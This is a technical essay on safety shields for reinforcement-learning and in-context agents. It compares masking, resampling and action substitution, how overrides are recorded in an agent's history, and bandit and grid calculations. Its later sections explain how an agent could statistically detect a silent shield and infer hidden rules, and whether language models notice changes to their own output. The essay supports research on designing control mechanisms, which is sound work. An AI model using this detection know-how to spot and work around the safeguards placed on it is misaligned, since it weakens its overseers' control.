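Choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost is useful when no action is entirely safe. Koenighofer and colleagues mention allowing only the safest possible action as a fallback once the agent has left the region where the shield can guarantee safety. Since the rule ignores reward, it may select actions that achieve nothing.

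When the shield refuses an action, it executes nothing, and the agent chooses again with an error message in its input. Suppose the agent does not repeat the forbidden proposal, and chooses the second action with probability q after reading the message. The executed policy is then (0, 0.3 + 0.5q, 0.2 + 0.5(1 − q)), which equals the masked policy when q is 0.6. An agent that ignores every message also ends up with the masked policy if the shield keeps refusing. If a refused attempt counts as a step, the refusal works like a fallback of "stay" with an explanation attached, and it uses up one of the 30 steps in an episode of SafeDarkRoom.

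### Why resampling gives the masked policy

Let α be the total probability of the allowed actions, which is 0.5 in the example. The agent executes action b after k rejections with probability (1 − α)^k π(b). Adding this up over all k gives

π(b) · [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + …] = π(b) / α

For the second action, the sum is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 + … = 0.6. A mask also divides each allowed action's probability by the total probability of the allowed actions, so the two policies are equal.

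They differ in computation, because resampling takes 1/α proposals per step on average, or two in the example. If the network gives "right" a probability of 0.98, the average is 50. A designer might therefore stop after ten proposals and execute a fallback, but all ten would be forbidden in 82% of cases, so the result would be closer to a fixed fallback than to a mask.

The equality depends on every proposal being a fresh draw from the same probabilities. If an agent always proposes its most probable action and that action is forbidden, it will repeat the proposal forever. A language model must not see its rejected proposals, or the reasoning that led to them, because they would change the probabilities for its next draw. The mask must also apply to complete actions, because masking token by token gives a different distribution.

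Suppose two copies of a frozen agent work in identical environments, one restricted by a silent mask and the other by silent resampling, and both histories record only executed actions. The first executed action has the same distribution in both cases, and the environment responds to it in the same way, so the histories have the same distribution after one step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the agent can't tell from its history which shield is in use. Whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses therefore doesn't by itself affect learning. Any difference an experiment finds between masking and substitution must come from the replacement rule or from what the history records.

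Published comparisons of masking and replacement usually vary more than the timing of the intervention. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on simulated pendulum balancing and drone stabilisation. All three kept the agents safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. But their mask rescaled every action into a box with the same centre as the full action space, which can leave out many safe actions. Stolz and colleagues, whose masks fit the safe region more closely, found a large advantage for masking on their walking task. Neither result shows that it is better to intervene before the agent proposes an action or after.

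### The post-posed shield and its ranked proposals

Alshiekh and colleagues built an early substituting design, the post-posed shield, from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows". An algorithm treats the specification and model as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and finds the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield forwards any proposed action that keeps the agent within these states. It replaces any other action with a safe one, which the basic design picks arbitrarily in advance.

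Because this could be restrictive, the agent can also submit several actions in order of preference. The shield executes the first safe one and selects a different action only if all of them are unsafe.

They also argue that an algorithm that converges on every Markov decision process will still converge under a shield, because the shield and the environment together form a new Markov decision process. This requires the shield to choose replacements with probabilities that stay constant over time. The agent may also need to observe the shield's internal state. In one of their examples, a valve must keep its setting for three seconds after every change, so the allowed actions depend on how long ago it last moved.

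They tested shields in four settings:

- On a 15 by 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Agents that made a single proposal, or that received a penalty for unsafe ones, settled on a worse path.
- A simulated car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster.
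- In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score.
- For the water tank with the valve, agents with and without a shield both reached the best policy, but the shielded ones got there much sooner.

On the grids, part of the faster learning came from extra updates. When the shield rejected a proposal, the agent updated its estimates for both the rejected action and the executed one, and with three ranked actions it could make up to four updates in one step. A frozen in-context learner makes no such updates, and it could gain something similar only if its history included which proposals the shield had rejected.

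### Several proposals, one executed action

In the steering example, proposals of 0.7, 0.8 and 1 all become 0.6, so they lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When an action consists of two or more numbers, aliasing affects all forbidden proposals on a line that runs outward from the same point on the safe region's edge, perpendicular to that edge. The agent gets no information about which of these proposals was closer to being safe.

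Markgraf and colleagues studied how aliasing affects training when the shield counts as part of the environment and when it counts as part of the policy. Their analysis concerns algorithms with two networks. An *actor* chooses actions, and a *critic* estimates their long-term value. For an actor that outputs one definite action u, training follows the gradient

∇θ π(s) · ∇u q(s, u)

The first factor describes how the weights θ change the action, and the second how the action changes the critic's estimate q.

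If the shield is part of the environment, the critic evaluates the proposed actions. An accurate critic gives 0.7, 0.8 and 1 the same value, so its slope is zero there and the actor gets no gradient towards the safe range. In a demonstration based on one state of a drone task, the proposals never reached the safe region in 50 updates, and even after projection they missed the best safe action.

If the shield is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions, and the gradient is also multiplied by the derivative of the projection. In the steering example, this derivative is zero beyond 0.6, because changing the proposal doesn't change the executed value. When an action consists of several numbers, the derivative removes only the gradient's component perpendicular to the edge of the safe region, but it removes more at a corner. The projection itself causes this loss of gradient.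 The flat critic is a less certain problem, because a critic with errors may still have some slope and let the actor escape.

In principle, the best achievable return is the same for both designs. Markgraf and colleagues also proved that the two make identical updates if the policy is random and the critic evaluates states instead of actions, as in the algorithm A2C. To compare them where they do differ, the researchers used TD3, an algorithm whose actor outputs a definite action, on four tasks. The table gives average returns, with values closer to zero being better. The last two columns show the best setting of each remedy:

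| Task | Shield in environment | Shield in policy | Environment, with penalty | Policy, with best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

When the researchers did nothing about aliasing, putting the shield in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and some training runs did not converge. Once they dealt with aliasing, putting the shield in the policy was often better, although returns varied widely between runs.

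The usual remedy with the shield in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the steering example, the penalty is 0.16w for a proposal of 1 and 0.01w for a proposal of 0.7, so the critic has a slope again. With the shield in the policy, the researchers tried two remedies. The first adds the squared distance directly to the training objective, but it can bring proposals only to the edge of the safe region. The second, their own, trains another critic to predict future penalties and can move proposals into the interior. Training took about 3 to 12 times as long with the shield in the policy as with it in the environment.

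Penalties can also do harm. In the navigation task, the best safe path runs close to obstacles. With A2C and the largest penalty weight, the average return fell from −19.5 to −56.1, and the number of interventions per episode rose from 57 to 100.

A frozen in-context learner computes no gradients after deployment, so the gradient problems can arise only while researchers train it. The loss of information remains after deployment. If the fallback at (5, 5) is "stay", proposing "right" has the same outcome as proposing "stay". If there were also an obstacle above, proposing "up" would have the same outcome. A penalty would help the agent distinguish these proposals only if the penalty appeared in the history.

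### Where substitution breaks down

A safe fallback can prevent the agent from ever completing its task. Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid and then placed obstacles across the path it had learned. The agent ran into them without a shield, but when a shield replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it halted in front of the first obstacle and stayed there. Stopping left it in the same state, and its value estimates were fixed, so it proposed the same move every time. An in-context learner's history grows with each failed attempt, so it may eventually propose something else, but only if the history shows that the move made no progress.

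The same fallback worked well in the second test, where a closed gate blocked the path until the third time step. The agent stopped at the gate and went through as soon as it opened. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been faster. So whether "stop" is a good replacement depends on the task, and a shield built only from safety rules has no information about the task.

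Most shields intervene only when the agent is about to take a forbidden action, and Jin and colleagues warn that this can make the agent oscillate at the edge of the safe set. A fallback that moves the agent can cause this. Suppose the shield replaces a forbidden step right at (5, 5) with "left". The agent moves to (4, 5), steps right to (5, 5), proposes the forbidden step again, and the shield sends it back. The agent can repeat this for the rest of the episode without breaking any rule.

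To fix this, their shield looks further ahead, checking whether the agent's policy stays safe over the next N steps. If it does not, the shield simulates moves from nearby states, with unsafe moves already replaced, and uses the results to update a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates. The agent then uses this copy to choose its actions, occasionally choosing at random so that it can escape loops. In the test with new obstacles, the agent was still circling after 30 steps with N = 0 but found a way around with N = 1. Across several starting cells, its paths with N = 1 were on average 6% longer than the best ones. Raising N to 2 reduced this to 5% but increased the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. Unlike an ordinary shield, the method needs a model of the environment that predicts rewards as well as dangers.

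Finally, a check may come too late for any safe replacement to exist. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank must stay below 100 litres. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, possibly with no outflow, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. A shield that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 94 litres. One second later, closing it would break the timing rule, and leaving it open for the required three seconds could bring the tank to 100 litres. Their shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

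Krasowski and colleagues build this foresight into the definition of a safe action. An action counts as safe only if every state it could lead to also offers a safe action, so an agent that starts in a safe state always has one available. Some projection methods instead compute a plan that ends in a region where the agent can stay safe indefinitely. If the shield finds no new plan at the next step, it continues with the old one.

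If the shield's model of the environment is wrong, or something unexpected pushes the agent out of the safe region, every available action may be forbidden. Resampling then never ends, and a ranked list contains no allowed action. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest preparing an emergency action, such as braking or landing. The shield can also choose the action with the lowest predicted cost, but it then executes an action that its own rule forbids.

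## Which action the history records, and what the agent learns from it

After a shield replaces an action, the system has to record that step in the history. Researchers who train an agent's weights can also account for the replacement elsewhere, such as in the reward or the gradient, but a deployed in-context learner has only the history to learn from. If an entry leaves out the action the agent proposed, the agent cannot learn from that proposal later. If it pairs an action with the wrong outcome, the error becomes part of the input to every later decision.

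### Four records of one override

When the agent in SafeDarkRoom proposes "right" at (5, 5) and the shield executes "stay", the entry for this step can take four forms:

- A *proposal-only* record contains "right" and the outcome.
- An *execution-only* record contains "stay" and the outcome.
- A *paired* record contains both actions and the outcome.
- An *explained* record adds the reason, for example that a rule forbids moving onto an obstacle.

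The outcome always comes from the executed action, so a history that records only the proposed action pairs it with another action's result. Here, "right" appears to leave the agent in place without penalty. If the fallback were "left", the entry would show "right" moving the agent from (5, 5) to (4, 5). Some networks, such as Headless-AD, infer what each action does from their history, and such a network could conclude that "right" means left.

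Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four similar options for agents that update their weights. The agent can train on the proposed action, on the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward, on the executed action, or on "both". The last option produces two separate training examples, one with the proposed action and a penalty and one with the executed action. Unlike a paired record, neither example shows that one action replaced the other.

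### One bandit under each record

A three-armed bandit shows how much the choice of record matters. A rule forbids arm A, and the shield replaces every proposal of A with arm C. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Arm C gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. B is the best allowed arm, and each play of C instead of B loses 0.2 reward on average.

The learner estimates the payoff of each arm and initially treats every payoff probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is a Beta(1,1) prior, and it has the same effect as starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After s successes and f failures, the estimate is (1 + s) / (2 + s + f). Suppose the learner begins by proposing A ten times, and C pays in four of those rounds. The estimates then depend on the record:

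| Record | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal-only | 0.42 (ten tries) | 0.50 (untried) | 0.50 (untried) |
| Execution-only | 0.50 (untried) | 0.50 (untried) | 0.42 (ten tries) |
| Paired | 0.43 (usually leads to C) | 0.50 (untried) | 0.42 (ten tries) |
| Explained | Forbidden | 0.50 (untried) | 0.42 (ten tries) |
| Masking, no overrides | 0.50 (untried, unavailable) | 0.57 (five tries) | 0.43 (five tries) |

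The value 0.42 is 5/12, rounded. The masking row assumes that the learner plays B and C five times each, and that B gives a reward three times and C twice.

**Execution-only.** The estimate for C is sound, but ten proposals have taught the learner nothing about A. This is a problem if the learner gives untried actions a bonus. UCB1, one of the algorithms with which Duan and colleagues compared their network, does so by choosing the arm with the highest score

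m + c √(2 ln t / T)

Here m is the arm's estimated payoff, t is the round number, c sets the size of the bonus, and T is the number of recorded tries, including the two imaginary ones.

With c = 1, A and B both score 2.05 in round 11, and C scores 1.05. Suppose the learner breaks the tie by playing B and receives a reward. In round 12, B scores 1.95 and A scores 2.08, so the learner proposes A and the shield plays C. The history still contains no play of A, so A keeps its large bonus, which grows with the number of rounds. B's bonus grows more slowly because B has been played once. The learner therefore never returns to B. It loses 0.2 reward per round on average, or 100 over 500 rounds.

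Other learners have milder versions of the same problem. Thompson sampling draws a possible reward for each arm from the learner's current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. Once the learner knows that B's reward is about 0.6, its beliefs about A are still uniform between 0 and 1. A's draw therefore exceeds 0.6 in 40% of rounds, so the learner keeps proposing A that often, at an average loss of 0.08 per round.

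Even a learner with no bonus and no random draws can get stuck. Suppose it always plays the arm with the highest estimate and prefers B in a tie. It stops playing B as soon as B's failures outnumber its successes, because B's estimate then falls below A's, which is still 0.5. If B succeeds with probability 0.6, the chance that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. After that, the learner gets no more evidence about B.

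These figures follow exactly from simple algorithms, and nobody measured them on a trained network. Laskin and colleagues' frozen network nearly matched UCB, but it may not compute the same scores. The loop is therefore only a prediction about in-context learners that explore similarly.

Recording only the proposed action prevents the loop. In round 11, A scores 1.05 while B and C score 2.05, so the learner proposes B or C instead. With more data, its estimate for A approaches 0.4, which is correct only in the sense that proposing A yields 0.4 on average. The shield and the bandit together behave like an ordinary bandit in which A yields 0.4 on average.

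But A's estimate now describes C's reward, and would be the same if A's own reward were 0.9 or if A caused serious damage. Exploration is also wasted. The shield has already played C ten times, yet C's estimate is still 0.5 and C still has the bonus of an untried arm. The learner has to learn C's reward again by choosing C itself, losing 0.2 reward per play.

**Paired.** With both actions in the record, the learner can estimate separately where a proposal leads and what the executed arm pays. The value of proposing a is then

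V(a) = Σ p(b | a) · μ(b), summed over all arms b

where p(b | a) is the probability that the shield executes b after a proposal of a, and μ(b) is the payoff of b. If the learner starts with one imaginary count for each possible execution, ten overrides give C a probability of 11/13 after a proposal of A, and give A and B 1/13 each. The value of proposing A is 0.43. Every later play of C improves this estimate too, so the learner does not have to study the same payoff twice.

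The paired record alone does not show whether A will ever go through. The learner in this example still gives A a 1/13 probability of doing so, because the ten replacements in a row could all have been accidents.

**Explained.** A stated reason can remove this doubt after one override. If the agent understands the reason and stops proposing A, it avoids the other nine plays of C, which would have lost 1.8 reward on average compared with B. How much the agent can infer depends on what the reason covers and on whether training taught the agent to use such information.

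Masking prevents both the loop and the false copy. Arm A still has its bonus for being untried, but the learner can only pick B or C. All ten rounds therefore go to arms it can use, and each outcome is credited to the arm that produced it. After the rounds assumed in the table, the estimates for B and C are already in the right order.

A substituting shield can have the same advantage as a mask, even though it acts after the choice, if it replaces A with the learner's next-ranked arm instead of always playing C and the history again contains only executed actions. In round 12, UCB1 ranks A first and B second, so the shield plays B, as a mask would. The loop therefore requires both a fixed fallback and a history that records only executed actions.

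### The same problem in clinical trials

A similar problem arises in medicine when a doctor assigns one treatment and the patient takes another. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) studies learners that can see both the assigned and the actual treatment. A learner that ignores the actual treatment, which corresponds to a proposal-only record, faces an ordinary bandit problem and keeps the usual regret guarantees. A learner that uses the extra information naively can lose those guarantees, which agrees with the worked bandit, where the more accurate label for C led to the worse result. The paper proposes hybrid algorithms that use the information and keep the guarantees up to a constant factor.

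*Instrument-Armed Bandits* (2017) shows that a standard algorithm that credits the assigned arm can learn which arm is best to assign without learning which treatment has the best effect. In the paper's simulations, a version of UCB that credited the treatment actually applied did not solve this problem either. A shield is an easier case in one respect, because a shield with a fixed rule and fallback always makes the same replacement in the same state, whereas patients who refuse a treatment may differ from those who accept it. However, no record can reveal the effect of an arm that the shield never plays.

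*Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (2018) comes closest to the calculation for the paired record. It models the probability of each implemented action given the chosen one, and derives versions of Thompson sampling for learners that see the implemented action and for those that do not. A learner can therefore be designed to handle overrides it does not see. A pretrained network may not do the same calculation, because its behaviour depends on the histories it was trained on.

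### When crediting the executed action is enough

Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a shield that substitutes actions can break the link between an action and its reward. They advise tying the reward to the action the shield chose, not the one the agent proposed. In the bandit, this is the right way to learn about C, but it is not enough when the agent also needs a reason to stop proposing A.

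Many methods do not follow this advice, even for agents that update their weights. Krasowski and colleagues list 17 general-purpose methods that replace or project actions. Six of these train the agent on the proposed action with a penalty, five on the proposed action alone, and only two on the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, do not train under the shield, or have no entry for this choice.

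Krasowski and colleagues also compared these options in their drone experiments. Training on the proposal with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with either replacement or projection. On average, these agents did better than agents without a shield. Training on the executed action, or on "both", helped with projection but hurt with replacement.

They suggest that this is because replacement usually changes an action more than projection does, so the agent's policy would have been less likely to choose the executed action. This matters most for PPO, whose updates assume that the current policy chose the actions in the data. They therefore recommend using the executed action only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose.

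The problem with PPO arises in the weight updates, so it cannot affect a frozen agent after deployment. The penalty's benefit seems more likely to carry over, because a penalty makes forbidden proposals look worse than their outcomes, which helps any learner that compares actions by reward. But the experiment does not test this, because its agents learned from a training signal, not from a history in their input.

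For an in-context learner, a history that records only executed actions can be enough if something else keeps the agent from proposing the forbidden action again. The shield may follow the agent's own ranking (as in the example with the next-ranked arm), the input may list the allowed actions at every step, or the network may have learned in training that actions like A are poor choices. If the fallback is fixed and none of these conditions holds, the history should show what the agent proposed.

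### Networks trained on their own actions

A better record helps only if the network can use it. The RL² network's input has one slot for the last action. In the pretraining that Duan and colleagues describe, the environment receives the action the network produced, so the proposed and executed actions never differ.

In a bandit, this makes the proposal-only record look normal. Duan and colleagues drew each arm's payoff probability uniformly from 0 to 1, so an arm A that pays off with probability 0.4 fits the training data well. The execution-only record looks stranger, because the network gives A a high probability and then its next input shows that C was played. This could happen once by chance, since the system draws actions at random. But if the network gives C a probability of 0.05 each time, the probability of ten Cs in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. The network saw practically no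 such runs in training, so its reaction is hard to predict.

On the grid, the execution-only record has a normal outcome, while the proposal-only record looks strange. The agent in SafeDarkRoom can walk onto obstacles, so in training a step right from the centre, (5, 5), led to (6, 5) whether or not an obstacle was there. The entry "right" followed by (5, 5) contradicts that experience. The entry "stay" followed by (5, 5) is consistent with it, although "stay" may not be the action the network was about to take. Whether a single-action record looks familiar therefore depends on the environment as well as the network.

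SCARED has a similar input format. It follows AMAGO, a design by Grigsby, Fan and Zhu for training transformers on long histories by reinforcement learning. According to *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, one part of the network turns each step's state, action, reward and cost into a vector, and a transformer reads the sequence of vectors. This format also has room for only one action per step. A designer who wants a paired record has to add an input for the second action before pretraining and include overrides in the training tasks. An input added after pretraining would connect to untrained weights.

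The system could partly work around this by recording the proposed action and using the existing cost field to add a cost of 1 for the override. At (5, 5), the entry would then contain "right", a reward of 0 and a cost of 1, just like the entry of an unshielded agent that hits the obstacle. Only the next state would differ, because the shielded agent has not moved. This would restore much of the evidence that the shield removed.

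The drawback is that SCARED, as Moeini and colleagues trained it, counts costs against a budget. With a budget of 5, five overrides would use up the budget without a single collision, and the agent might become too cautious to reach the goal. The system could leave the override costs out of the budget it reports to the network, but then the costs in the history would no longer add up to the budget used, which is another mismatch with training.

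Pretraining with the shield in place avoids some of these mismatches. The *Q-Barrier* experiments did this in SafeDarkRoom, where the shield lowered the probability of actions with a high predicted cost before the system drew one. The training histories recorded the drawn action, so the network had already been trained on histories shaped by the shield. The training losses used the same action. One part of the network learned to predict the action's reward and cost, and the policy learned to imitate the action when it seemed better than the policy's average choice.

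In the environments with numerical actions, the shield had only one candidate action per step during training, so it could not change the choice, whereas at test time it had eight. These environments differ from SafeDarkRoom in too many other ways for the results to show whether this difference between training and testing mattered. The shield also adjusts probabilities before an action is sampled instead of replacing a proposed action, so the experiments do not compare the four ways of recording an override.

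### Networks trained on other agents' actions

In algorithm distillation, the actions in another algorithm's logs serve as both input and target. If that source algorithm trained under a shield, the designer can choose which actions to log. If the logs contain only its proposals, the network learns to imitate those, and if they contain only executed actions, it learns to imitate the algorithm and the shield combined. If the logs contain both and the proposals are the target, the network could learn how a capable algorithm changes its proposals after an override. In the standard method, the source algorithm runs without a shield, so the proposed and executed actions are the same.

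The decision-pretrained transformer of Lee and colleagues relies even less on a link between its own earlier choices and the recorded actions, because those choices play no part in its training. For the bandit data, Lee and colleagues generated the actions at random and often gave one arm much more weight than the others, so a history in which C appears repeatedly is normal for this network.

Their theory makes an explicit assumption about how these actions were chosen. For a data set D of states s, actions a, next states s′ and rewards r, the probability of a task given the data is

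P(task | D) ∝ P(task) · Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, Dᵢ₋₁, task) · P(rᵢ, s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, task)

The product runs over the steps i, and Dᵢ₋₁ is the data before step i. The middle factor describes how the actions were chosen, and the last describes what they led to. Lee and colleagues assume that the choice depends only on the current state and the earlier data, not on any other knowledge of the task. The middle factor is then the same for every possible task and cancels out. They call such data compliant.

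Lee and colleagues proved that all data sources that meet this assumption and cover the same possibilities lead to the same ideal predictions. A random program and a learning algorithm could therefore generate the data equally well. An expert who already knows the best arm would violate the assumption. When they included such expert choices in the training data in an experiment, the resulting network was more cautious than the original about actions with little data, much like an algorithm designed to choose pessimistically.

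Under a shield, recording only the proposed action and recording only the executed action cause different problems in this formula. A proposal-only record satisfies the assumption, because the agent chooses proposals from the state and its history alone. But it makes the last factor wrong, because the network evaluates a reward that came from C using A's payoff. An execution-only record gets the last factor right but may violate the assumption. The assumption holds if A is forbidden in every task, because the replacement then contains no information about the present task. It can fail in SafeDarkRoom, where the shield uses a map of the obstacles, so its choices depend on facts about the room that are not in the agent's data.

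The same applies to masking, because a mask uses the same map. An ideal network trained on compliant data ignores what the choice of an action might show about the room. It can still learn correctly from the outcomes, as long as each outcome is recorded next to the action that produced it. So for such a network, recording only the executed action harms the estimates less than recording only the proposed one.

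It does not prevent the loop. Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their network behaves like posterior sampling, which for bandits is Thompson sampling. If it were trained on arms with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would keep proposing the untried arm A in about 40% of rounds, as in the calculation above. They note that histories at test time can differ from those in training, especially when the network collects them itself, but they did not test a network whose choices a shield replaces.

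## What the agent can infer from a rule, told or untold

The shield in SafeDarkRoom uses a map of the obstacles, which the agent does not have. Whenever the shield removes or replaces an action, it acts on information the agent could use. The agent's input determines how much of that information reaches it.

### What a visible rule shows

Suppose the agent stands at (5, 5) with an obstacle on its right and free cells on its other three sides. A visible mask lists the allowed actions, and "right" is missing. From this list the agent can infer, before it takes a step, that there is an obstacle on its right and that the other three cells are safe.

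With override notices, the agent gets the same information one attempt at a time. It proposes "right", reads that the shield executed "stay" instead, and has used a step. It can check a free cell only by moving there, and must step back before checking the next one. Checking all four neighbours takes at least six steps of a 30-step episode, or five if a refused proposal does not count as a step.

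Both the list and the notice can leave out what the rule is about. The list at (5, 5) shows that one move is unavailable in one cell. The agent should expect "left" to be unavailable at (7, 5) as well only if it infers that the rule concerns the cell (6, 5) and not the move. A language model can learn this from a stated reason such as "obstacle at (6, 5)", but a network that cannot read must have learned the connection in training.

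A mask can also reveal information unrelated to danger. In Zhang and colleagues' chess experiments, the program removed moves the model had tried, but never the move the engine ranked highest. A model that worked this out could rule out every missing move as the highest-ranked one without analysing the position.

Under a silent rule, the agent can still draw conclusions from the choices in its history, and some of them will be wrong.

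### Taking one's own action as evidence

Seeing an action and choosing it justify different conclusions. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a farmer's sprinkler. The season influences how long the sprinkler runs, so a farmer who observes that it ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, while one who sets it to ten minutes learns only what that much water does to the pavement. In causal inference, do(d) means that someone set a quantity to the value d rather than observing it.

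A sequence model, a network trained to predict the next item in a record, can confuse the two cases. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's games. The model predicts well when it only watches the expert, because if the expert opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1.

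Now the model plays without being given the prize's location. Nothing favors either box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. This choice enters its history in the same form as an expert's choice, so the model then assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

Let θ be the location of the prize, a the box opened and o what it contains. A model that treats the action as evidence computes

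P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

A model that treats the action as its own intervention computes

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means that the values for the different θ still have to be divided by their sum. The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that a player told θ would choose a. This factor is informative if the expert chose the box but misleading if the model did, because the model's choice did not depend on θ. Before anyone looks inside the box, the second formula correctly leaves the probability at 0.5. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the first formula gives zero for both locations, because the expert never found a frog.

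Ortega and colleagues also tried a less extreme case, a bandit with five arms. The best arm pays off with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model plays arm 3 and gets nothing. The second formula lowers the probability that arm 3 is best from 0.20 to 0.08, but the first raises it to 0.33. The first formula multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 6 because arm 3 was chosen, and by 1/3 because it didn't pay. Each further failure doubles these odds again, so the model becomes more confident in the arm as it keeps losing.

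The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each formula. When the agent treated past actions as evidence, it played arm 3 in 19 rounds of one run and collected 5 rewards in that run, although arm 1 was best. It mostly played arm 2 in another run and settled on arm 1 only in the third. When it treated past actions as interventions, it ended up mostly playing arm 1 in all three runs.

The delusion arises only if the actions in the training data came from someone with information that the record omits, so some in-context learners are less vulnerable than others. Algorithm distillation imitates a learning algorithm that had to discover the task from its own history. That algorithm's actions therefore reveal little that the network can't learn from its context, provided the context reaches back far enough. Lee and colleagues train a network to predict the best action from data that can come from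 random behaviour. Their method resembles the remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose, in which the agent acts and is then trained on the action an expert would have taken at that point. The agent's own action enters the history but is not imitated.

Language models are more prone to this delusion because they learn from text by people who knew more than they wrote down. Ortega and colleagues add that the delusion does little harm where observations quickly reveal the task.

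### When the shield has the missing information

Suppose a shield has been told where the prize is and sometimes opens that box instead of the one the agent chose. The shield's action is evidence about θ, just as the expert's was, so the factor P(a | θ) belongs in the formula. The probability that the prize is in box 1 should rise to 1 if the agent's history shows that the shield opened that box, but stay at 0.5 if it shows that the agent opened it at random.

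The silent case, where the history does not show who chose, lies in between. Suppose the shield chooses in half of the games and the agent chooses at random in the rest. If the prize is in box 1, someone opens box 1 with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the prize is in box 2, someone opens box 1 with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both locations were equally likely beforehand, so after box 1 opens, the correct probability that it holds the prize is 0.75.

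An agent that assumes every unmarked action is its own stays at 0.5 and wastes the evidence. If it instead assumes that an expert chose them all, it goes to 1 and is wrong in a quarter of the games. To reach 0.75, the agent needs some idea of how often the shield acts and what the shield bases its choices on.

Marking the shield's actions lets the agent tell when it needs more evidence, but doesn't make its best guess right more often. With marks, the guess is always right in half of the games and right half the time in the others, which averages to the same 75% as without marks. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the right box and can look inside first for a penalty of 0.3. Without marks, it should never look, because it averages 0.75 by never looking and 0.7 by always looking. With marks, it looks only when it made the choice itself, and averages 0.85.

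The same reasoning applies on the grid. Suppose the agent knows that the other three neighbours of (5, 5) are free and gives a 30% probability to an obstacle on the right. It proposes each of its five actions with probability 0.2, and the shield replaces a forbidden "right" with "stay". The history then shows "stay" with probability 0.4 if there is an obstacle and 0.2 if there is not. The correct probability of an obstacle depends on what the agent's input shows:

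| What the input shows | Probability of an obstacle on the right |
|---|---|
| "Stay", with no sign that a shield exists | 0.30 |
| "Stay", and a general statement that a shield turns forbidden moves into "stay" | 0.46 |
| The same statement, with a mark on this "stay" as the shield's | 1 |
| The same statement, with marks in use but none on this "stay" | 0.30 |
| A list of allowed actions without "right" | 1, before the agent acts |

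With only the general statement, five "stay" entries at (5, 5) would raise the probability to 0.93. Each entry reveals less under silent masking. If the agent has been told that a mask exists but not what it removes, a single "stay" raises the probability only to 0.35, because removing "right" increases the probability of "stay" from 0.2 to 0.25.

An ideal reasoner would reach these conclusions, but a trained network may not. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an observed action and the same action chosen by the model as two different symbols, which the network has to learn separately. A sequence of three yes-or-no items then has 64 possible versions instead of 8. A mark showing who chose an action therefore helps only a network that has learned what the mark means or can read an explanation of it.

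### The traces of a silent rule

An agent that isn't told about a shield can still find statistical signs of one. Suppose its policy at (5, 5) gives "right" a probability of 0.5 and "stay" a probability of 0.05, and its history shows "stay" on five visits in a row. If its actions were executed unchanged, the probability of this would be 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. If a shield silently replaces "right" with "stay", each "stay" has a probability of 0.55, and five in a row have a probability of about 5%. An agent that initially gave such a shield a 1% chance should now be more than 99.9% sure of it.

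A silent mask leaves an action missing from the agent's history instead of leaving an odd entry there. If "right" has a probability of 0.5, the chance that it never appears in ten draws is 1 in 1,024 without a mask and 100% with one. After ten such draws, the same agent should be about 91% sure that something removes "right". Silent resampling has the same effect because it produces the same histories as a mask.

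The trace is strong only if the rule forbids something the agent would otherwise do often. An action with a probability of 0.05 is missing from ten draws 60% of the time even without a rule, and its absence would become as surprising as in the first case only after about 135 draws. A rule against actions the agent would rarely choose is therefore hard to detect, though it also changes little about what the agent does.

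All of this assumes that the agent can compare its history with the probabilities its policy gave at each earlier step. A frozen network could in principle recompute them, though it would need a different set for every step because the policy changes as the history grows. The training methods for grid agents do not require it to do so. Whether networks do anything like this is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from language models.

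### Whether language models notice changes to their output

A language model has the information needed for such a test, because it computes a probability for every token it might write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads probability across the possible next tokens. They gave five models trained as assistants the same replies to 20 prompts. Each model had written some of the replies, and the other models had written the rest. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

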